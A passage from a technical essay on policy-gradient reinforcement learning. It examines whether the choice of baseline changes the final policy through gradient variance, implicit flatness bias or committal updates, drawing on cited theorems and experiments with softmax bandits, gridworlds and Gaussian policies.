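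This explains why people care about variance, but it doesn't show that variance has no other effect. The bound concerns how much $J$ rises in one step, not where the parameters go. To second order, noise with covariance $\Sigma$ changes the expected return by $\tfrac12\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the return. The bound replaces this term with its worst possible value, $-\tfrac12\beta\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, which drops the alignment between noise and curvature that the flatness arguments depend on. The bound is therefore compatible with the view that noise selects flat policies.

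*Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) proves something closer to the standard view for a special case. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere and in every direction, the average position of a noisy run equals the position of the noiseless run at every step, and more noise never lowers the expected loss. This holds because the gradient of a quadratic is linear in the parameters, so random displacements cancel on average. In the $uv$ model of the previous section, the gradient is not linear and the displacements produce a drift. The theorem illustrates what the standard view would mean for neural networks, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds for them.

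### Training on data that never repeats

Most of the supervised evidence that noise helps comes from training that goes through the same examples many times. Vyas and colleagues compared this with *online* training, where every batch is new. They used three pairs of network and dataset:

- ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. The repeated-data runs used 50,000 of them.
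- ConvNext-T, another image classifier, on ImageNet. They approximated online training here with ten passes over randomly altered images, and used a tenth of the dataset for the repeated-data runs.
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on C4, a large collection of web text. The repeated-data runs used about 100 million tokens.

They compared runs after equal numbers of gradient steps, which removes the computational advantage of small batches. On repeated data, the low-noise runs improved faster at first, then levelled off at a worse test loss, and the noisier runs overtook them. On new data, the low-noise runs stayed ahead throughout. (Per example processed, larger batches did worse, which is why small batches still make sense as a way to save computing.)

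A lower loss in the less noisy runs could mean that noise sends training down a different, worse path, or that it slows training along the same path. Vyas and colleagues call the second explanation the "golden path" hypothesis, and they tested it by reducing the noise partway through training. They trained GPT-2-small with a batch size of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then raised the batch size to 512. The loss dropped sharply and from then on followed the curve of a model that had used 512 from the start, shifted to the right. So the noisy run was on the same path but some number of steps behind. With ResNet-18, the curves matched without any shift. When they instead added noise midway, the loss jumped and then followed a noisy run's curve.

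Two networks with the same loss can still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the *total variation distance* between models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two assign to each possible output, averaged over test inputs. One ResNet-18 run used batches of 32 for 1,500 of its 12,000 steps, then batches of 512. Soon after the switch, its distance from a low-noise model at the same loss was almost identical to the distance between two low-noise models with different random seeds. The result was the same when all the runs shared one starting point, and the language models behaved similarly.

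This is good evidence that early noise has no lasting effect on predictions in these settings. The null result also applies to baselines better than a positive result would, because if reducing all the noise with a larger batch changes nothing, reducing only the part from sampled actions probably changes nothing either, provided that action noise behaves like example noise.

In the test, however, a model that was still training with small batches did differ measurably from the low-noise models at the same loss. A run that keeps a poor baseline until the end resembles this case, unless its step size shrinks enough to suppress the noise.

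A network that never sees an example twice cannot overfit, but it can still benefit from regularization, so the online result is not trivial. Vyas and colleagues found that a little weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) improved the test loss even when every training example was new. They also don't claim that the golden path is universal. It fails in some toy problems and in parameter space, partly because networks can permute their units without changing their function.

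The finding appears to conflict with the variance penalty that Smith and colleagues derived, because their derivation covers a single pass through the data. Both can be right if the penalty exists but is too weak to change the predictions of networks like these.

### Later tests and a counterexample

The result for repeated data has held up in larger models. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on a fixed pool of a billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. The largest model did best with batches of 64 sequences, reaching a validation loss of 2.977, compared with 3.124 for batches of 512. Slow optimization can't explain the gap, because the 512 run ended with the lower training loss. Min says the benefit likely comes from implicit regularization by noise.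 But batches of 16 are noisier still, and they led to more overfitting than batches of 64. Small batches also mean more steps per pass, so varying the batch size isolates the effect of noise only crudely.

Recent papers on language-model pretraining, which usually makes a single pass over the data, mostly treat batch size as a question of efficiency. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that starting with small batches and enlarging them gave a slightly lower final loss than using small batches throughout, with 43% fewer gradient steps. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) also finds that growing the batch gives a lower validation loss than small-batch training. Both results fit the standard view that noise does little harm early in training but hinders it later. Neither paper tests whether the resulting models compute the same function.

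*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical case in which the standard view nearly holds. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, and it learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. With fresh data, SGD noise delays the learning of each component but doesn't change their order. The noise also vanishes once a component is learned, so training ends where noiseless training would. The analysis assumes the layers stay balanced and aligned, but experiments without those assumptions agree qualitatively. If the targets contain random errors, the noise persists and the parameters end up spread around the solution.

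Fresh data alone, however, does not guarantee a golden path. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a network of two ReLU units. Training on the first task makes the units near-copies of each other, and weight decay keeps shrinking the angle between them. A second task then rewards separating them. Noiseless training separates them after a delay proportional to the length of the first phase, but SGD on fresh inputs can fail to do so for a time that grows exponentially as the step size shrinks.

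The cause is a shortage of useful inputs. Only inputs that activate one unit and not the other push the two apart, and these are a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of the total. All the others pull the units closer together on average. Before the first useful input arrives, the angle keeps shrinking, so the expected number of useful inputs in all the remaining training is only about

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{\pi\lambda\eta},$$

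where $b$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. With $\delta=10^{-6}$, $b=16$, $\lambda=0.05$ and $\eta=0.001$, this is 0.1, so most runs never meet one. The exact gradient always includes their contribution, however small.

The theorem covers only about 1% of random initializations, and SGD with small enough steps does recover if the first phase has a fixed length. But it proves that noise can change the outcome when no example repeats. It is less clearly a problem for the standard view of baselines, because the effect comes from which inputs are sampled, and a baseline doesn't influence that.

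Models could also match in test loss and test predictions but differ in some other way. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained language models on simplified datasets to the same, lowest possible loss and found that the flatter models did better on later tasks. They also prove that minibatch noise favours flatter minima in language models. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared models with 60 million parameters at equal pretraining loss and found that those trained with sharpness-aware minimization forgot less when later trained on a new task. In one comparison, fine-tuning on computer code raised their pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even where they made the pretraining loss worse. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate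 Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate at the end of training makes models sharper and more prone to forgetting.

So equal loss is weak evidence that two models are the same. But the two 2026 papers changed the optimizer or the learning rate, not the amount of noise at a fixed learning rate. They are relevant to baselines mainly because a better baseline allows larger steps.

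### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Noise seems to help most when training repeats the same data. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to do without noise in that setting by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computing each step from all 50,000 training images.

| Training method | Gradient steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
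| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

About 18 of the 20 percentage points separating full-batch training from SGD were due to an optimization problem. Taking more steps and capping their length fixed it, bringing the training loss close to SGD's. The remaining two points were a difference in generalization, and closing that gap required an explicit penalty on the squared gradient of each small block of images. Smith and colleagues derived this penalty as implicit in SGD. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as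 one would expect if SGD already applies it implicitly.

The runs in the table still cropped and flipped the images at random. Geiping and colleagues removed that randomness too by generating ten altered copies of the dataset in advance and keeping them fixed. On these images, full-batch training with the penalty reached 95.11%, and SGD reached 95.20%.

These experiments show that noise can be replaced, at least for image classifiers, but not that it has no effect. The replacement imitates something the noise does, and without either one, the network fitted the training data about as well but did worse on new images. The kind of noise also mattered. Adding simple random noise to the original full-batch gradient gave 61% or 79%, depending on the form of the noise, far below SGD.

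Min's experiments suggest something similar for language models. Combining documents into new sequences on every pass and regularizing word embeddings raised the best batch size from 64 to 128 for the two smaller models, which makes sense if other regularizers can partly replace noise. Min also tried adding structured noise to the gradients of large batches, but this produced no clear or consistent gains.

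If baseline noise did favour better policies, a developer might get the same benefit, and train faster, by combining a good baseline with an explicit penalty. This isn't guaranteed to work. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, prove that for any regularizer fixed in advance, there is a learning problem whose expected loss is convex where minimizing the regularized training loss fails but a single pass of SGD succeeds.

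The examples in the construction have so many coordinates that an irrelevant one will probably fit the training set by chance. A penalty on the squared size of the parameters that is strong enough to stop the learner from using the irrelevant coordinate also keeps the learner from reaching the right answer. However, SGD uses each example only once in this comparison, while the other method reuses a fixed sample, so SGD's advantage may come more from fresh data than from noise.

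### Fresh, reused and policy-dependent data

The supervised evidence supports the standard view of baselines more strongly if the data in policy-gradient training resemble the data in online training. The actions are the part most like online data, because the policy samples new answers each time a prompt comes up. A baseline controls only the noise from sampling actions, so this comparison matters most, and it favours the standard view.

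However, developers often train a language model on a fixed set of prompts, or a game-playing program on a fixed set of levels, and reuse each one many times. A policy can then do well on the training levels and badly on new ones, as a network can when trained repeatedly on the same images. In experiments with repeated data, less noise gave worse test results, but that noise came from the choice of examples in each batch, which a baseline doesn't affect.

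Label noise, which makes training drift towards flatter solutions, is a closer comparison because it also gives the same inputs a new random error each time they return. A finite set of prompts therefore weakens the standard view to the extent that action noise, like label noise, persists late in training.

PPO adds another kind of repetition by making several passes over each batch of sampled actions before discarding it. If we ignore clipping and changes in the gradient between steps, $K$ small steps of size $\eta$ on one batch share the same sampling error $\xi$. Their errors add up to $K\eta\xi$, with variance $K^2\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$. With a fresh batch for each step, the errors would partly cancel and the variance would be $K\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)$. Four passes over one batch therefore give four times the variance of one pass over each of four fresh batches.

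A few passes over the same batch count as one larger step in the progress bound, so the noise still slows progress. But during those passes the policy trains on a small, fixed dataset, and it can fit the random variation in that batch, including any error from the baseline. PPO's clipping limits this overfitting, and the next batch has different random variation.

The most important difference from the supervised experiments is that a policy generates its own data. In those experiments, the dataset stays the same whatever the network does, so a run set back by noise still trains on the examples it needs to recover. The recovery after a switch to larger batches relied on this. When noise makes a policy less likely to choose a good action, the policy samples that action less often and gets less of the data that would correct the error.

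The two-action example shows how large this effect can be even without further noise. The exact gradient is $p(1-p)$, so for small steps the better action's probability grows at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2$ per unit of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). Reaching $p=0.5$ takes about 13 units from $p=0.1$ and about 1,013 from $p=0.001$. A noisy stretch that pushes $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore makes the recovery take about 76 times as long. With one sampled action per step, the policy would at first try the better action only about once in a thousand steps.

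The progress bound still holds here, because $J$ is a fixed function of the parameters regardless of how the data is generated. A defender of the standard view can also fairly call this a delay, since the exact gradient always points towards the better action. But training time is limited, and if the developer stops after 200 units, the run that fell to $p=0.001$ ends with a policy that almost never takes the better action.

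## The case that baselines act through early commitment

A third view is that the choice of baseline can change the final policy because it affects whether an update pushes the policy towards the action it has just tried or away from it. A low baseline makes the policy repeat its early choices, good or bad, while a high baseline makes it try other actions. On this view, the size of the gradient noise does not explain why the final policy changes.

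### Reinforcing whatever was sampled

If the baseline is lower than every reward, each update makes the sampled action more likely, even when it is the worst one. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour *committal*. A baseline above most of the rewards makes most sampled actions less likely, which they call *non-committal* behaviour.

To see how this relates to variance, compare the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ with a baseline that differs from it by $d$:

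$$(R-b^*-d)\,s(a)=(R-b^*)\,s(a)-d\,s(a).$$

The score points towards the sampled action, so a baseline that is 0.8 too low adds a push towards that action, and one that is 0.8 too high adds an equally strong push away from it. Each push averages to zero and adds the same variance.

The baselines 0.9 and −0.7 in the two-action table form such a pair. With a step size of 1, one sample of the worse action raises its probability from 10% to about 17% under −0.7 and lowers it to about 5% under 0.9. Under −0.7, the policy is then more likely to sample the worse action again, and each new sample raises its probability further.

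This is still an effect of gradient noise, since all baselines would give the same run if the program computed the exact gradient. The dispute is about whether the noise's total variance matters or how the noise depends on the sampled action.

### Equal variance, different endpoints

Chung and colleagues tested this with three actions whose rewards are fixed at 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy is a *softmax* table, which has one parameter $\theta_a$ per action and chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. Most of their experiments use the *natural policy gradient*, which multiplies each update by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. For a softmax table, this amounts to changing only the sampled action's parameter:

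$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\alpha\,\frac{R-b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Dividing by $\pi(a)$ makes the updates for rare actions very large. It also means that the update for a common action doesn't shrink as the policy becomes more certain, unless $R-b$ shrinks.

They recomputed $b^*$ at each step and compared it with $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$. The last two give gradient estimates with equal variance. They also ran the value baseline. In one set of runs, the policy started with about a 0.6% probability of choosing the best action and an 88% probability of choosing the worst. In another, it started with equal probabilities for all actions.

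| Baseline | Bad start | Equal probabilities at the start |
|---|---|---|
| $b^*-\tfrac12$ | Commits quickly, in many runs to the 0.7 action | Some runs still miss the best action |
| $b^*$ | Some runs end at the 0.7 action | Performs very well |
| $b^*+\tfrac12$ | All runs reach the best action | All runs find the best action, but returns vary more |
| Value baseline | All runs reach the best action, slowly | Performs very well |

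This is good evidence that variance alone doesn't determine where training ends. However, the baselines $b^*+\tfrac12$ and $b^*-\tfrac12$ have equal variance only at the same policy, so once two runs reach different policies, their noise differs too. The perturbation of one half is also large for rewards between 0 and 1, and Chung and colleagues report weaker effects with small step sizes and better starting policies.

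The failed runs ended with a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, so a developer who knew what reward to expect could see the failure. The experiment doesn't test whether a baseline affects the choice between policies that earn the same reward.

### How a policy gets stuck for good

In the two-action example, a bad start can become permanent. Under the natural gradient, $\theta$ changes by $\alpha(1-b)/p$ after the better action and by $\alpha b/(1-p)$ after the worse one. With $b=-1$, each sample of the worse action lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha$, so $p$ falls exponentially as long as only the worse action is sampled.

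The policy then has less and less chance of correcting itself. If it starts at $p=0.5$ with a step size of 0.5, the probability that it never tries the better action, however long training lasts, is about 24%. With a step size of 0.1, it is about 0.2%. Chung and colleagues ran this problem 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. The policy converged to the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

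These failures alone don't count against an explanation based on variance, because $b=-1$ is also much noisier than $b^*$. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem, since it makes both possible updates positive. To separate the two explanations, Chung and colleagues analysed baselines of the form $b^*+\varepsilon$. In this example $b^*=1-p$, so the updates are

$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\Big)\ \text{after the better action,}\qquad \alpha\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-p}\Big)\ \text{after the worse action.}$$

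When the policy almost always picks the worse action, $p$ is close to 0 and the update after that action is about $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is less than −1, this update is negative and moves the policy further toward the worse action. They prove that the policy then has a positive probability of never recovering. If $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better action. So $\varepsilon=-2$ can trap the policy at the worse action forever and $\varepsilon=2$ cannot, even though the two have equal variance at every policy.

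A baseline can also be too high. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, sampling the better action always lowers its probability. The proof then shows only that $\theta$ exceeds any given level at some point, not that it stays above it.

If committal updates cause failures by changing which actions the policy samples, the failures should disappear when a separate policy chooses the actions. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, as long as the separate policy keeps every action's probability from falling too fast and the updates are reweighted to keep them unbiased. The separate policy could, for example, follow the learned policy half the time and choose at random the other half. This sampling scheme can even increase the variance when the learned policy is close to uniform, which is further reason to doubt that variance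 explains the failures.

### A failure at minimum variance

Chung and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the minimum-variance baseline can fail where a noisier baseline succeeds with probability 1. The proof uses the same three rewards and starts with equal probabilities. At the start, $b^*$ is about 0.57, below the middle action's reward of 0.7, so sampling the middle action makes it more likely. As this happens, the formula for $b^*$ gives that action's reward less weight, and $b^*$ falls towards 0.5, the average of the other two rewards. The gap between 0.7 and $b^*$ therefore never closes, and the policy has a positive probability of sampling only the middle action for ever.

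A baseline of 0.85 prevents this. Sampling the best action raises its probability, and sampling either of the others lowers that action's probability, so the best action becomes more likely after every update. Chung and colleagues call any value between the best and second-best rewards a *gap baseline*. When the three actions are equally likely, the gradient estimate with a baseline of 0.85 has about 1.9 times the variance of the estimate with $b^*$.

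The theorem shows that lower variance is not always safer, but it offers little practical guidance. To choose a gap baseline, a developer has to know the two highest rewards, which is much of what training is supposed to find out. The failure may also be rare at ordinary step sizes, given how well $b^*$ did in the 40 runs that started from equal probabilities.

### Why the value baseline works

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural policy gradient can converge to a bad action when rewards are positive and there is no baseline. With the value baseline $V$, it converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward after $t$ updates is at most a constant divided by $t$. The variance is unbounded in both cases because it contains terms such as $(r(a)-V)^2/\pi(a)$, where $r(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$. These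 terms grow without limit as the probability $\pi(a)$ of choosing some of the actions approaches 0. Reduced variance therefore can't explain why the baseline prevents convergence to a bad action.

The paper's explanation depends on how fast a policy's probability of choosing any other action falls while it keeps sampling the same one. If that probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ at step $t$, the policy has a probability of exactly one half of never choosing another action. If it is $1/(t+1)$ instead, the probability of having chosen no other action after $N$ steps is $1/(N+1)$, which goes to zero. So a policy whose probability of choosing another action falls no faster than $1/t$ will eventually choose one.

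Without a baseline, each sample of a common action with a positive reward raises its parameter by about the same amount, so the probability of every other action falls exponentially. The value baseline stops this because the policy's average reward approaches the reward of whichever action dominates:

$$r(a)-V=\sum_{a'\ne a}\pi(a')\,\big(r(a)-r(a')\big)\;\le\;1-\pi(a)\qquad\text{for rewards between 0 and 1.}$$

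As the policy becomes more certain, $r(a)-V$ shrinks, and so does the update. Repeatedly sampling action $a$ then raises its parameter only logarithmically, so the probability of the other actions falls no faster than $1/t$.

For example, suppose the actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0 have probabilities of 0.001, 0.989 and 0.010. The average reward is about 0.693. Sampling the middle action changes its parameter by about 0.007 times the step size, compared with 0.71 times without a baseline. Sampling the best action increases that action's parameter by about 307 times the step size. Such rare, large updates make the variance very high, but this one makes the best action more likely. When rewards are fixed, an update with the value baseline never lowers the average reward, because it either raises the probability of an above-average action or lowers that of a below-average one.

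The paper also proves that training with a constant step size converges at the rate $1/t$ on tasks with many steps, if the exact values are available and training can start from any state. The theorem for noisy rewards is weaker evidence that variance doesn't matter, because it requires a step size proportional to $\pi(a)$, which cancels the division by $\pi(a)$ and keeps the parameter updates bounded. This step size also depends on the true average rewards.

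A policy that converges at a rate of $1/t$ can still take a very long time to reach the best action. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best two had average rewards of about 0.97 and 0.95, and the policy began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before the policy moved to the best action.

### Ordinary gradients commit more slowly

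REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO use the ordinary gradient, which makes permanent failure much harder than the natural gradient does. For a softmax table, the ordinary update to a sampled action's parameter contains the factor $1-\pi(a)$, so it shrinks as the policy becomes more certain of that action, whatever the baseline. In the two-action example with $b=-1$, sampling the worse action lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha p$ instead of $\alpha/(1-p)$. During an unbroken run of such samples, $p$ falls only like $1/t$, slowly enough that the policy eventually tries the better action.

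Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges to the better of two actions with any bounded baseline, if the step size decreases at a suitable rate. Later papers extend this result to any finite number of actions and to constant step sizes. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove convergence at the rate $1/t$ for a sufficiently small constant step size. They call the baseline in the earlier natural-gradient theorem unrealistic and show that the ordinary gradient doesn't need a baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, and cites earlier experiments in which softmax policies learned with a step size of 16,384.

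Both convergence theorems concern an algorithm without a baseline, but they allow rewards of any bounded size, including negative ones. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore gives another problem that the theorems cover, so with the ordinary gradient, any constant baseline, however low, eventually leads to the best action. The theorems assume that no two actions have the same average reward, so they don't cover choices between equally good actions.

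In these simple problems, then, the commitment view of the ordinary gradient is a claim about limited training time, but the delay can be very long. In the two-action example with a negative baseline, let $k$ be the step size multiplied by $|b|$. The probability that the policy still hasn't tried the better action after $n$ steps falls like $n^{-1/k}$. With $k=10$, training a thousand times longer only halves this probability.

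Chung and colleagues also ran the ordinary gradient on the three-action problem for a fixed training time. When all three actions started equally likely, some runs with $b^*-\tfrac12$ didn't reach the best action in time, while all runs with the other baselines did. When the best action started with a probability of about 2%, a few runs with $b^*$ didn't reach it in time either.

In one experiment by Mei and colleagues, however, subtracting the running average reward made progress slower than using no baseline. They used ten actions with noisy rewards and started the best action at a probability of 2% or 3%. They suggest that the average soon approached the reward of the dominant action, so sampling the best action raised its parameter by less than it would have without the baseline.

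That explains only half of the update. Without a baseline, each sample of the dominant action also slightly lowers the best action's parameter, whereas with the average-reward baseline such a sample hardly changes that parameter. The average update is the same either way. A more plausible explanation is that committal updates also reinforce good actions. Without a baseline, a few lucky samples of the best action can quickly make it much more likely. If so, a committal baseline can help or harm a run, depending on which actions the policy samples early.

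It isn't clear how well the distinction between ordinary and natural gradients carries over to large networks, which are usually trained with Adam. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so it may partly undo the slowdown that helps keep the ordinary gradient from committing too fast. None of these theorems covers Adam, but *Small steps no more* notes that methods which rescale the gradient to a fixed length can also commit too fast.

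### Tasks with many steps

Chung and colleagues also tested baselines in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The program starts in one room. The two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. Later rewards count for slightly less, but the farthest goal is still the best. To isolate the effect of the baseline, they calculated the exact value of every action instead of estimating it, and used the natural gradient with $b^*+\varepsilon$ in each state. They ran the experiment 50 times with each baseline.

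Policies with lower baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and often earned less. With $\varepsilon=-1$, the average return was zero because the policies got stuck on behaviour that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, but those policies kept varying their actions and never quite reached the best possible return. These results match the three-action experiments and extend them to a task in which early choices determine which parts of the environment a policy explores.

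The ordinary gradient gave less consistent results in the same grid. The baselines $b^*+\varepsilon$ and $b^*-\varepsilon$ led to similar returns. Chung and colleagues suspected the perturbations were the wrong size, because the unperturbed updates varied from about 0.001 to 0.1. When they scaled the perturbations to match, higher baselines made the policies more varied, but this lowered their returns. They say the differences between the two gradients "are not fully understood".

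In a smaller grid, however, the ordinary gradient behaved more as the commitment view predicts. A nearby goal was worth 0.8 and a more distant one 1. Higher constant baselines made runs more likely to find the distant goal, and negative ones made them converge faster, sometimes on the nearby goal. The gradient's variance also differed between these baselines, so this experiment can't separate the effect of commitment from that of noise.

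Chung and colleagues expect committal behaviour in all tasks of this kind, because it depends only on whether the reward is above the baseline. But the proofs for softmax tables assume that each action in each state has its own parameter. In a neural network, an update after one action also changes the probabilities of other actions and of actions in other states. These updates can make a rare action more likely without it being sampled, or reduce its probability almost to zero.

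### An estimator that uses noise to escape

A policy that has nearly settled on a bad action gets little help from the ordinary gradient. The average update is tiny, and so is the noise, since both shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, propose an update in which the noise remains. After sampling action $A$, the ordinary estimator changes every parameter, and the alternate estimator changes only the sampled action's parameter:

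$$\text{ordinary: }\ (R-b)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=A]-\pi(a)\big),\qquad \text{alternate: }\ (R-b)\,\mathbb{1}[a=A],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=A]$ is 1 for the sampled action and 0 for the others. If $b$ equals the policy's average reward, the two have the same average. But if the policy chooses an action with probability 0.9999, the ordinary estimator multiplies $R-b$ by 0.0001 for that action, while the alternate estimator uses all of it.

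They tested this on three actions with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each reward. The policy started out almost certain to choose one of the actions that averaged 0, with a probability of about 0.005% on the best action. Within 1,000 steps, the alternate estimator learned a good policy, while the ordinary estimator and even the exact gradient learned nothing. The noise moves the dominant action's parameter at random, and with a step size of 1, a hundred moves are typically enough to cancel its initial lead of 10. When they removed the reward noise, every method failed.

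So noise can do more than slow training. It can change which policy a run has reached by the end of training, and in this case it helped. But the helpful noise came from the rewards, and no baseline can remove that noise, so the result doesn't show that the noise a baseline controls has the same effect.

The baseline also changes the alternate estimator's average update. A baseline $b$ that is too high lowers the parameters of common actions more than those of rare ones, which makes the policy more uniform, while one that is too low makes the policy more deterministic. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and a baseline fixed at 4, the average update moves the policy towards probabilities of about 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55. A larger batch would reduce the random movement but not this effect.

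Garg and colleagues confirmed this by starting a learned baseline at either 4 or −4. Starting at 4 greatly helped the alternate estimator escape a bad policy, while starting at −4 made it worse than the ordinary estimator, even when all the actions began with equal probability. The ordinary estimator was less sensitive to the starting baseline, which Garg and colleagues attribute to its lack of bias. They describe their result as a stronger form of the effect that Chung and colleagues had found.

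They also tested the alternate estimator on a task in which a program learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and swapped the left and right controls halfway through training. Before the swap, the critic estimated the return at about −200. Returns then fell far below this, so the baseline was too high, and the alternate estimator made the policy more varied until it found a new solution. The ordinary estimator, with the settings that had worked best before the swap, never recovered. The advantage was smaller on a second control task and with a neural network.

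Garg (2021) says in *Analysis of an Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the project began as an attempt to reduce variance, which helped slightly on single-decision problems but didn't seem useful on larger ones. The thesis also reports that the alternate estimator did much worse than the ordinary one, even with a high starting baseline, on a chain of states where choosing actions uniformly is a poor way to explore.

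## Does baseline noise have the shape that favours flat solutions?

The flatness argument applies to baselines only if the noise they control resembles gradient noise in supervised learning in two ways. It must be largest in the directions where the return curves most sharply, and it must persist after training has found a good policy. Nobody seems to have measured either property for baseline noise, so the case rests mostly on algebra.

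### The covariance of a baseline error

The total variance gives the size of the noise, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ also gives its directions. Suppose a program uses the baseline $b=\bar b+e$, where $\bar b$ is any reference baseline and the error $e$ is independent of the sampled action and its reward. Expanding the square gives

$$\Sigma_b=\Sigma_{\bar b}+\mathbb{E}[e^2]\,F-2\,\mathbb{E}[e]\,C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\bar b)\,s\,s^{\top}\big].$$

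If the error has mean zero and variance $\nu$, the last term disappears and the covariance grows by exactly $\nu F$, because the error adds $-e\,s(a)$ to the update and the Fisher matrix is $F=\mathbb{E}[s\,s^{\top}]$.

A constant error $d$ adds $d^2F-2dC$. When the reference is the minimum-variance baseline, the diagonal entries of $C$ sum to zero, so the cross term $-2dC$ doesn't affect the total variance. But $C$ is usually not zero, so a constant error also moves noise from some directions to others.

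Label noise has a similar structure. A random error in a training target adds a random multiple of $\nabla f$ to the gradient, where $f$ is the network's output, so the noise covariance is proportional to the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$. Wu and colleagues write the Hessian of the squared-error loss as this average plus a term that contains the remaining prediction errors. That term is zero at a perfect fit, so the covariance of label noise is proportional to the Hessian there.

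The Hessian of the return is a different matrix. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general formula, which for a single decision becomes

$$\nabla^2J=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(s\,s^{\top}+\nabla^2\log\pi)\big],\qquad\text{while}\qquad F=\mathbb{E}[s\,s^{\top}]=-\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log\pi].$$

The Hessian weights each action's contribution by its reward, but $F$ doesn't depend on rewards. If two actions both earn 1, the return is the same whatever the policy does, so the return's Hessian is zero everywhere. But $F$ is 0.25 when the policy picks each action half the time, and a baseline error still moves the policy. *Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2022) similarly finds that, for policies that always pick the same action in a given state, the Fisher matrix need not approach the Hessian even at the best policy.

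This changes how noise could select among equally good solutions. In the small-step limit that Shalova and colleagues study, label noise produces a steady drift along the set of perfect fits, with no random motion. For more general noise of this type, their limit also includes random motion. Baseline noise can produce such motion wherever neighbouring policies earn the same return but choose actions with different probabilities.

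Whether baseline noise favours flat policies depends on how closely $F$ matches the curvature in a given task. The match differs greatly between Gaussian and softmax policies.

### A Gaussian policy on target

Suppose a policy chooses a single number, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It draws the action $a$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ in state $x$ and a fixed standard deviation $\tau$. The reward is $-(a-y)^2$, where $y$ is the target action for that state.

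Write $a=\mu_\theta+\tau z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The score is then $(z/\tau)\nabla\mu_\theta$. If the mean is on target in every state, the reward is $-\tau^2z^2$, and the noise has covariance

$$\Sigma=\kappa M,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\mu_\theta\,\nabla\mu_\theta^{\top}\big],\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\tau^2z^2+b)^2z^2\big]}{\tau^2}=15\tau^2+6b+\frac{b^2}{\tau^2}.$$

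The curvature of the return here is $-\nabla^2J=2M$, so the noise is exactly proportional to the curvature, whatever constant baseline the program uses. The noise also persists at the best mean, because the policy keeps sampling actions on either side of it. It behaves like label noise in both respects.

The baseline can also affect the stability limit, the highest curvature at which training can settle. To calculate this limit, suppose there is one state and one parameter, and let the mean miss its target by a small distance $\delta$. The noise then gains a part proportional to $\delta^2$, much as SGD noise grows with the loss. Each step multiplies the mean squared miss by

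$$1-2\eta h+\tfrac{k}{4}(\eta h)^2,$$

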